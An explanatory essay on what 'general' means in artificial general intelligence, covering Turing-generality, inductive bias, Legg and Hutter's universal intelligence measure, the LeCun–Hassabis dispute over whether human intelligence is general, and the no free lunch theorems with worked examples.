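# Does general intelligence need general algorithms? Architecture, assumptions and the cost of generality

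## What can it mean to call an intelligence general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do many kinds of task, as a person can, rather than only play chess or predict the shapes of proteins. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, but they disagree about what "general" means. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions by whether the system must do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the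 range of tasks is, from anything at all down to the important things that humans can do. The definitions differ widely on both.

It can also be unclear what "general" describes. Someone who asks whether AGI needs general algorithms may be thinking of the machine, the procedure that trains it, the processes inside it after training, or its test results.

### Four layers of a system

A general machine can run a program that is not general, as when a laptop runs a route planner. Nothing in the laptop's processor or memory is designed specifically for roads, and with other software the same machine can edit photographs or keep accounts. The route planner can only take a road map, a start and a destination, and return the shortest route between them, which it does quickly and exactly.

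The laptop's processor and memory are its *architecture*, the fixed structure of memory, operations and connections on which algorithms run. A programmer wrote the route planner, but a neural network acquires its abilities through training. The network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and the connections between them carry adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose engineers train one network on translation, arithmetic, chess and route finding together. The arrangement of units and connections is the architecture, which stays fixed while a *learning algorithm* changes the weights. This algorithm is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly works out what small change to each weight would reduce the network's errors on the training examples and makes those changes.

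After training, the network has some procedure for turning a map and two addresses into a route, called a *learned algorithm*. No programmer wrote it, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out what it is. The remaining layer is *observed capability*, which is what the system gets right in tests.

A system's capability is a poor guide to the algorithm it has learned. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two people finding their way around a town. Alice, who has just moved there, memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Both can make Alice's usual trips, and Alice may even be quicker. The difference between them shows only when they go to an unfamiliar address. Similarly, a network that passes a route-finding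 test could contain something like Alice's list or something like Beth's map, and an examiner could not tell which if the test used only routes from the training data.

### Machines that can run any program

The precise notion of a general machine comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which internal state the machine enters next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. The device is crude, but computer scientists believe that for every algorithm there is a Turing machine that can carry it out.

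An ordinary Turing machine does only the job specified in its table. A *universal Turing machine* can imitate any other Turing machine step by step when its tape holds a description of that machine and the machine's input. We now call this description a program. Any system that can imitate every Turing machine in this way is Turing-complete, which this report calls *Turing-general* from here on.

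The definition assumes unlimited time and memory. No real laptop has either, but people call laptops Turing-general because they would be if someone kept adding memory. A machine that meets the definition could run the right program, but there may be no practical way to find that program, and it might not finish in any useful amount of time. The definition is weak enough that virtually every programming language meets it. Whether a neural network does can depend on how people use it. Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that a single pass through a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is not Turing-complete, but the loop in which the model keeps reading its own output is, provided that the text can grow without limit.

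### Why a learner needs assumptions

A machine that can run any program still needs a way to choose one, and data alone cannot determine the choice. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a question like those in IQ tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, on the rule that the $k$th number is $2k$. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those first four numbers, and its fifth is 58.

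The formula can be rearranged as $2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$. The long product is zero for the first four terms, so it leaves them unchanged, and it adds 48 to the fifth. Changing the coefficient in front of the product can make the fifth term any number. A learner that answers 10 must therefore prefer some rules to others that fit equally well. This preference is its *inductive bias*, and it may be built in without anyone stating it. For example, a program that can represent only straight lines will answer 10 because it cannot express the alternative.

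A *prior* is an inductive bias written as a probability for each hypothesis before any data come in. Suppose a learner gives the rule $2k$ a prior probability of one in a hundred and the long formula one in a million. Both rules predict 2, 4, 6, 8 with certainty, so seeing those numbers leaves the odds between them at 10,000 to 1, and the learner's preference for 10 over 58 as the next number comes entirely from the prior.

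Most people would defend that preference by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit, one should favour the simplest. To make "simplest" exact, theorists use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, $p$ is a program for it, $\ell(p)$ is the program's length, and $x$ is the object, such as a string of digits. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

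No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. A short program for $x$ puts an upper bound on the complexity of $x$, but no general method can rule out a shorter program. The value also depends on the machine $U$. Moving to another universal machine adds at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets the new machine run the old one's code. This length is fixed, so it is negligible for a very long string but possibly decisive for a short one. Hernández-Orallo, who builds intelligence tests from letter sequences, rejects the sequence a, b, b, c, c for a related reason. Two rules of similar length continue it differently, so simplicity does not clearly favor either. "The $n$th letter $n$ times" gives c next, while "one a, then each letter twice" gives d.

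### Four senses of "general"

In one sense, an intelligence is general if its architecture is Turing-general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appealed to this sense in a public dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Hassabis argued that such an architecture can, in theory, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. But this claim about learning goes beyond Turing-generality, which guarantees only that a suitable program could run on the architecture, not that the system's learning algorithm would find it.

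"General" can also mean that a single learning algorithm serves for every task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not even play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, carried over to other games much better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts how a variant of them broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games.

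Most definitions of AGI aim to capture *general-purpose capability*, which comes in degrees and means doing well, or quickly learning to do well, across a wide range of tasks that matter, by whatever internal means. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, defines a general agent as one with similar success over many tasks, and notes that an agent that fails at everything would count as perfectly general under this definition. The capability people want from AGI requires a decent level of success as well as similar success across tasks.

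The most demanding sense is *universal intelligence*, which means success across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter went through dozens of definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made the range as wide as they reasonably could. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

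The agent, $\pi$, is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. A cleverer agent also keeps a tally of the results, in case the coins are biased.

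$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so this value lies between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. As far as anyone knows, a program could simulate the physical world.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights each environment and works as a prior. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor by halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. Perfect performance adds 1/1,024 to the score in an environment of 10 bits and about one millionth in one of 20 bits, so an agent would have to master 1,024 environments of 20 bits to make up for failing at one of 10 bits.

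Surprisingly, Legg and Hutter's measure ranks a very simple learner above Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of which action brought which reward after each observation, takes the action that looks best nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher because it earns a little reward in a vast number of simple environments, while Deep Blue earns reward only in chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses, so they allow that some machine learning algorithms might outscore us.

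AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, is at the top of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with prior weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, updates those weights as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because $K$ is incomputable. The theory also assumes infinite computing resources, as *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) acknowledges.

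Researchers, including the measure's own inventors, dispute how seriously to take it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the score is "entirely subjective", because it depends on the choice of universal machine. The fixed number of bits that separates two machines looked harmless in the definition of $K$, but the measure uses it in an exponent, so a difference of 500 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{500}$. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, concede that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to judge a system meant to be useful in ours. That last point seems to me to matter most for AGI.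 The measure gives "success everywhere" an exact meaning, but a designer could greatly raise a system's score without making it more useful to anyone.

### One sense without another

The laptop has a Turing-general architecture, but when new it has no learning algorithm and hardly any capability. Installing the route planner gives it one narrow capability.

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding successful actions, shows that a learning algorithm can be general without producing systems that have general capability. The same technique produced strong players of many Atari games, but Hernández-Orallo observes that those systems had to relearn from scratch when a game changed slightly.

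A system can also be broadly capable without a general learning algorithm. Suppose it consisted of a thousand specialist programs, each written by hand, and a menu that sent every request to the right one. It would be widely useful if the thousand tasks were well chosen, but none of its programs would be general. Hernández-Orallo warns that average scores on large benchmarks can rise in a similar way, through many tricks that each work on a few tasks.

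A system with more universal intelligence can also be less capable at useful tasks. Genewein and colleagues write that a large transformer may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, although AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set widens towards all computable tasks. They note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is an architecture together with a training procedure. A fair comparison with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

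### The claim to be tested

With these distinctions, one can argue without contradiction that a general intelligence needs a general architecture and specific algorithms. On this view, the architecture should be Turing-general so that it can run any procedure the system might need. The algorithms should be specific because a method's *power*, meaning how efficiently it solves the problems it applies to, comes from exploiting what is particular about those problems. For example, people who want a laptop to find better routes write a better route planner rather than try to make the laptop more general.

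The learning algorithm is a difficult case for this view. Gradient descent looks general because it trains the many-task network on both chess and translation, but that network has inductive biases that suit some data better than others. On a rival view, a capable mind owes its breadth to a few learned procedures that work on almost any subject. Beth's map is a small example, since what she learned from it would also help her avoid rush-hour traffic or lay out the streets of another town.

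The claim could be wrong at either layer. Broad capability might be possible on an architecture that is not Turing-general. Researchers who study the internals of capable systems might also find that one general learned algorithm accounts for most of what those systems can do.

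## Is human intelligence general or specialised?

People often treat the human mind as proof that general intelligence is possible. A human brain can learn to farm, argue a case in court or prove a theorem, so it seems that a machine could do the same if engineers knew how the brain does it. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the premise that human intelligence is general. He said so in a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, and again in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, in which he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer".

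### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun said in an interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December 2025, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion."

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that a Turing-general architecture makes a system general. By that standard, he argued, human brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, are both general because they are approximately Turing machines.

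In his reply, also on X, LeCun agreed that a human brain with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said that it is hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

Turing based his machine on a person calculating by hand. Anyone who can follow a table of rules without making mistakes could, with enough paper to serve as the machine's tape, carry out any program, including a chess engine. If the engine examines ten million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, the person would have to calculate for 19 years without a break to reproduce one second of the engine's work.

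The two claims about the brain are compatible because Hassabis allows unlimited time and memory, while LeCun is talking about what a brain can do with the time and memory it has. LeCun's concession barely weakens his position, since a person can patiently follow someone else's rules without any insight into the problem, and this is hardly what people admire in human intelligence.

### How many tasks could a brain perform?

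LeCun's main evidence that these limits matter is a count of possible visual tasks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He treats each fibre as either on or off, and a visual task as a function that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of signals. Detecting whether a cat is in view is one such task.

The numbers are easier to follow with fewer fibres. Two fibres can carry four patterns (both off, both on, or only one of them on). Each pattern can get a yes or a no, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible functions. Every extra fibre doubles the number of patterns and therefore squares the number of functions. Ten fibres allow 1,024 patterns and about $10^{308}$ functions. For a million fibres the figures are

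$$2^{10^6} \approx 10^{301{,}030} \text{ patterns} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{2^{10^6}} \approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}} \text{ functions.}$$

LeCun then estimates an upper limit on the number of functions human brains can compute. He assumes that a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each takes at most 32 bits to describe. Describing all the wiring then takes at most $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so there are at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ possible wirings. If each wiring computes one function, brains can compute only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions, which is why LeCun told Fridman that "we are ridiculously specialized."

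The transcript of that interview gives the number of functions as two to the one million, which is really the number of patterns. If that figure were right, there would be far more wirings than functions, since $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ is much larger than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and the argument would fail. The arithmetic holds with the correct figure.

It is much less clear that the conclusion tells us anything about people. To be able to represent every function, a machine needs at least one bit of memory for every pattern. The brain's $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits are too few for 52 fibres. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe could represent any possible way of sorting black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels into two groups, but it would not have enough memory to do the same for images of 17 by 17. By this standard every physically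 possible machine is ridiculously specialised. A human being and a thermostat both score practically zero, so the count does not help explain how they differ.

The count also gives every function equal weight, though nearly all of them are patternless. Fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full table of its answers. In a typical function, two images that differ by a single pixel get unrelated answers. No learner could infer such a function from examples, because the answers it had seen would give no information about the others. Recognising a cat is one of the rare functions with a pattern, and so, presumably, is every other visual task that people have wanted done. Being able to compute the patternless functions as well would not make a brain more useful.

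LeCun sketched a reply to this in 2019. He said we feel general because we cannot imagine the tasks that lie beyond our comprehension. He compared this to the way physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and call everything they don't know about the individual molecules entropy, or heat. The molecules may be moving in some strongly structured way that we are "not wired to perceive".

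If the world is full of structure that people cannot perceive, human intelligence is seriously limited, because a better mind could exploit what we miss. But the number of possible functions is not evidence of this, since nearly all of them have no structure. People have also discovered a good deal of structure that their senses cannot detect, such as radio waves and the genetic code.

Another of LeCun's examples from 2019 seems to me much stronger. Imagine that a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the million fibres into a fixed random order. The signal loses no information. LeCun says that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. Nobody has done the operation, but his prediction is easy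 to believe. The task has plenty of structure and would obviously be worth learning, and the shuffle itself can be described in only a little over two megabytes. The visual cortex would fail because its inductive bias, a built-in preference for local patterns, no longer suits the data.

However, engineers with a recording of the shuffled signal could probably unscramble it. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar in brightness, so the fibres whose signals match most often are likely to be neighbours, and a computer could rebuild the picture from enough of these pairs. This suggests that the visual cortex is specialised, but that people can still overcome its limits, slowly, by reasoning and using tools. Whether human intelligence looks general therefore depends partly on whether we count the tools.

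### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun also uses chess to argue that human intelligence is not general. "Chess. We suck," he said on the podcast. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat them at chess. He attributes this weakness to the brain's hardware. Looking ahead means exploring a branching tree of moves and replies, and the brain is too slow and has too little memory to explore much of it.

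An experiment with Go fits this diagnosis. In the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, the philosopher Cameron Buckner recalls that AlphaGo's developers switched off its tree search, so that it chose moves by pattern recognition alone. It still played at the level of a skilled human. People may likewise be good at the pattern recognition these games require and poor at the search.

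In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun and the podcast host Shwartz-Ziv, apply the argument to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They say it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does, so he is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels". If he is the best that human adaptation can produce, then people cannot adapt to every task, at least not to a high level. They add that some animals can do things we cannot, such as navigating by echolocation.

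The chess example shows that human play has low power, meaning that people solve chess problems inefficiently. It shows much less about generality, the range of problems that people can take on. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, play a recognisable game and then go on to checkers, which Deep Blue could not do. Whether Carlsen counts as a success depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is what talented people achieve, humans will pass nearly every test, but Goldfeder and colleagues rightly object that this reasoning is circular, because it defines generality in human terms. If the pass mark is the best that any machine can do, a generalist fails at anything for which someone has built a better specialist.

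Hassabis answered the chess argument by saying it was amazing that people could invent chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to evolution but draw the opposite conclusion, writing that people have an incredible ability to adapt "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address".

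Designing a 747 does not seem to fall within that range. Even if it draws on evolved abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, those abilities extend far beyond the tasks for which evolution selected them, and most people would call that general. The paper's claim that our abilities are uneven is more convincing, since a task that feels difficult to us may not be inherently difficult. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that what people find easy, such as walking, is often hard for computers, while chess turned out to be much easier for them. LeCun makes a similar point about calculus. Science fiction writers once imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, which ordinary software can now do.

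### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that human-level ability is the wrong target for AI research. Their paper defends five positions: human intelligence is not general, an AI can be extremely useful without being general, neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means, the existing definitions are inadequate, and the field should aim instead for what they call *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI).

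They judge definitions by three criteria. A definition must be feasible, so that someone could in principle build what it describes. It must be consistent, so that anything that meets it really is general. And it must be assessable, so that researchers can measure progress towards it. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence fails on feasibility, they argue, because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Hassabis has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They call this inconsistent because it covers only human cognitive tasks. They argue that the definition in OpenAI's charter is impossible to assess because testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

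The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "universal". A general hospital treats most human illnesses, and its name isn't a contradiction just because it doesn't treat animals. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling over a word. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field, and that researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating humans. That is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it doesn't show that Hassabis's definition contradicts itself.

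Their own definition requires a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure this by how fast the system learns new skills. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts and so needs no human labels. They also favour world models, which predict how a situation will change if the system takes a given action.

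SAI has some trouble with the third criterion itself. To measure speed of learning, a tester still has to choose which skills to test, and the list of useful skills is as open-ended as the list of benchmarks the paper criticises. The definition excludes useless tasks, but the paper acknowledges that it does not yet define utility precisely and leaves that debate to others. Speed also depends on what a system already knows. A system trained on Spanish will pick up Portuguese sooner than one trained on Korean, even if the two learn equally well. The AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition, which the paper considers the closest to its own, measures how efficiently a system acquires skills after allowing for its prior knowledge and experience. SAI's stated metric is speed alone, although the paper elsewhere mentions efficiency under limited resources.

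SAI is close in substance to what Hassabis calls general. Like Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues care about what a system can learn rather than what it can do at the start, and accept that a finite system must specialise. The main difference is that Hassabis asks what an architecture could learn with enough time, memory and data, while SAI emphasises learning speed. SAI is also more ambitious in one respect, because it must be able to beat people at everything they do, whereas Hassabis's AGI only has to match them. A system that met the definition of SAI would have general-purpose capability by almost anyone's standard.

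Goldfeder and colleagues reply directly to Hassabis's point about Turing machines. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, although LeCun had granted this on X for a brain with unlimited paper. But they say the question is beside the point because, with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". LeCun's count led to the same conclusion and has the same weakness. To show that the sliver is too small, they would need to say which problems outside it are worth solving.

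### A general intelligence that is not universal

In the same month, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took the opposite view in *Nature*, arguing that large language models already have general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and limited by later standards but already general-purpose.

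According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, Chen and his co-authors say that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within those domains. It need not be perfect, resemble human thought or exceed human ability. It also need not be universal, because no individual can do every cognitive task.

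They argue that universality is too much to ask, and that a general intelligence need not have every ability. Their example is that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and a human cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same kind of fact, about echolocation, to argue that humans are not general. The two groups already agree about what the animals can do, so further discoveries about octopuses or bats could not settle which group is right.

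Chen and his co-authors call LeCun's view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous. They treat humans as the standard example of general intelligence and ask whether AI meets the standards we apply to one another. They sort the evidence into tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. In early 2026 they judged that the best models had reached the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

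Critics quickly attacked the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds the question more troubling than the answer. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that the article defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Story argued that if human tasks set the standard, motor control should be among them. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related objection using Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test. A machine passes if it can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, which takes more than language.

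Another critic, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, rejects judging intelligence by behaviour. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right reply to anything a tester typed, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because his point is about what the word "intelligent" means. But size matters a lot for understanding how a capable machine works. LeCun's arithmetic shows how quickly such a table outgrows any physical memory, so a real system that copes with a huge variety of new inputs must exploit patterns in them. The brain's capacity is tiny compared with the table. LeCun counts this against the brain's generality, but it also means the brain cannot rely on memorised answers.

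Beyond vocabulary, the two papers disagree about whether faster learning means greater intelligence. Critics of language models often say that children learn from far fewer examples. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a single year. For Goldfeder and colleagues, the faster learner is more intelligent. LeCun makes a similar point in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

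Two chess masters can be equally good at chess without being equally intelligent. If one learned the game in a year and the other took longer, most people would expect the faster learner to do better if both took up Go. Past speed of learning is a clue to how someone will do at tasks they haven't been tested on, so it matters a great deal for a system that has to deal with new situations. It matters less if the system's makers can train it in advance on nearly everything it will be asked to do.

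### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute disappears once each side says which tasks count and how much time and memory a system may use.

| Standard | Tasks that count | Time and memory | Do people meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's count | Every yes-or-no function, all equally | What one brain has | No |
| Hassabis's "general" | Anything computable | As much as the task needs | Yes, approximately |
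| SAI, from Goldfeder and colleagues | All human tasks and other useful ones | Limited, and faster learning is better | No, since it must be able to beat them |
| Chen and his co-authors | Most human cognitive tasks | What people normally have | Yes, by assumption |

Someone could accept every row of this table without contradiction. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun describes the issue as partly "a question of vocabulary". He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and says he objects only to the word "general". Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 both men also said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

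Easwaran thinks much of the debate confuses Turing's idea of universal computation with whatever kind of intelligence humans have. A universal Turing machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so if intelligence includes responding in time, the universal machine may be less intelligent. Easwaran accepts that people are more general than thermostats or calculators, but doubts that humans can be ranked this way against some animals, corporations or neural networks, because each does well on a different range of problems.

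A person is clearly more general than a calculator, because a person can do nearly everything useful that a calculator can, though more slowly, and much more. When each system can do things the other can't, the comparison depends on how much weight each task gets. LeCun's count weights all functions equally, Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, and Chen and his co-authors give more weight to what people do. For someone deciding what to build, it makes the most sense to weight tasks by usefulness, and by that standard human intelligence is fairly general, though it has large gaps.

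One substantive disagreement is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues expect progress to come from many specialised systems, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Yet their definition of SAI describes a system that can learn either task. These views are consistent if a broad learning algorithm produces a separate specialist for each job. Hassabis, by contrast, calls foundation models "general", and each of these handles many kinds of task with a single trained network.

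They also disagree about how much generality a learner must give up because its resources are finite. LeCun cites the no free lunch theorems, mathematical results about the limits of learning algorithms, and says that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Hassabis accepts that, given the theorems, any real system must specialise to some degree, but he thinks such a system can still be "extremely general".

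## Does the no free lunch theorem rule out a general learner?

LeCun and Hassabis both accept the no free lunch theorems but disagree about what follows from them. The theorems, most of them from the 1990s, show that no method of learning or searching beats its rivals on every possible problem. People often read them as proof that a general-purpose learner cannot exist and that each domain needs a learner designed for it. If that reading is right, broad capability requires many specialized learners, and a Turing-general architecture would not help, because the theorems cover every possible method of making predictions from data, on any machine.

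### Three versions of the theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, dealt with supervised learning, in which a learner is given some cases with their correct labels and has to label others. He counted only errors on cases outside the training data, so memorising that data doesn't improve a learner's score. Loosely, he showed that for any two learning algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many possible problems as B does.

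Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a simple special case. Suppose there are finitely many cases and $k$ possible labels, and let $F$ be the set of all ways of labelling the cases. Then for every algorithm $A$ and every choice of training cases $S$,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} L_A(f, S) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $L_A(f, S)$ is the share of unseen cases that $A$ gets wrong when $f$ is the true labelling. The average is one half with two labels and nine tenths with ten, the same as for random guessing.

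One absurd-looking consequence of Wolpert's result is that, averaged over all possible problems, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. You hold back some of the labelled data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same procedure but keeps the algorithm that makes the most errors.

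Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. An algorithm looks for the point with the lowest cost in a finite set, and can learn about the costs only by picking a point and asking for its cost. Let $d_m$ be the sequence of costs it has found after trying $m$ different points. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

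where $f$ runs over every possible assignment of costs to points. It follows that any measure of success that depends only on the costs found has the same average for both algorithms. For someone looking for the highest point in a landscape, always stepping uphill is on average no better than always stepping downhill.

The theorem ignores running time, and it does not apply to methods that use more than the scores of complete solutions. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, for example, because it drops a partial solution once it clearly cannot beat the best complete one found so far. A route planner that adds up the lengths of individual roads can likewise reject a route before completing it.

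The version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give in their textbook has no average in it. For every learner, there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, provides a computer-checked proof of the exact statement. Take any algorithm $A$ that learns yes-or-no labels, and any number $m$ of training examples smaller than half the number of possible cases. Then there is a probability distribution $D$ over labelled cases for which some rule makes no errors at all, and yet

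$$P_{S \sim D^m}\left(L_D(A(S)) > \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{7}$$

In words, if $A$ trains on $m$ random examples from $D$, there is at least a one-in-seven chance that its error rate will be above one in eight. The limit on $m$ hardly matters in practice. There are about $10^{77}$ possible black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, so no real training set could include half of them. The successful rival could be a program that ignores the data and always outputs the right rule for this one task.

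### A proof with three switches

A learner has to predict whether a lamp is on from the positions of three switches. The switches have eight possible settings, and the learner has seen what the lamp does in five of them. If the wiring could be anything, there are eight ways the lamp might behave across the other three settings. The table shows how many answers the learner would get right with each of two sets of guesses.

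| Lamp in the three unseen settings | Right if the guess is off, off, off | Right if the guess is on, on, off |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 3 | 1 |
| off, off, on | 2 | 0 |
| off, on, off | 2 | 2 |
| off, on, on | 1 | 1 |
| on, off, off | 2 | 2 |
| on, off, on | 1 | 1 |
| on, on, off | 1 | 3 |
| on, on, on | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The other six possible guesses also average 1.5. In each unseen setting the lamp is on in four of the eight rows and off in four, so either guess is right half the time. The five observations make no difference, because the same eight rows remain possible whatever the learner has seen. This proves Wolpert's result for the small case, and the same reasoning works for any number of switches.

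The textbook theorem needs only a little more argument. Choose $2m$ cases and consider every way of labelling them. The learner sees at most $m$ of them, so at least half are new to it, and on average over the labellings it gets half of the new ones wrong. Its average error is therefore at least one quarter, so there is at least one labelling on which its error, averaged over training samples, is at least one quarter. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the learner's error on that labelling must be above one eighth with probability at least one in seven over the training samples.

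Suppose the learner knows that exactly one switch controls the lamp, and that the lamp is on when that switch is up. That leaves three possible wirings instead of 256. The learner puts only the first switch up. If the lamp comes on, the first switch controls it. If not, the learner puts only the second switch up, and the result shows whether the second or the third controls it. Two well-chosen examples are therefore enough to predict whether the lamp is on in the other six settings. Examples with all the switches down or all of them up would not help, because the three wirings give the same result.

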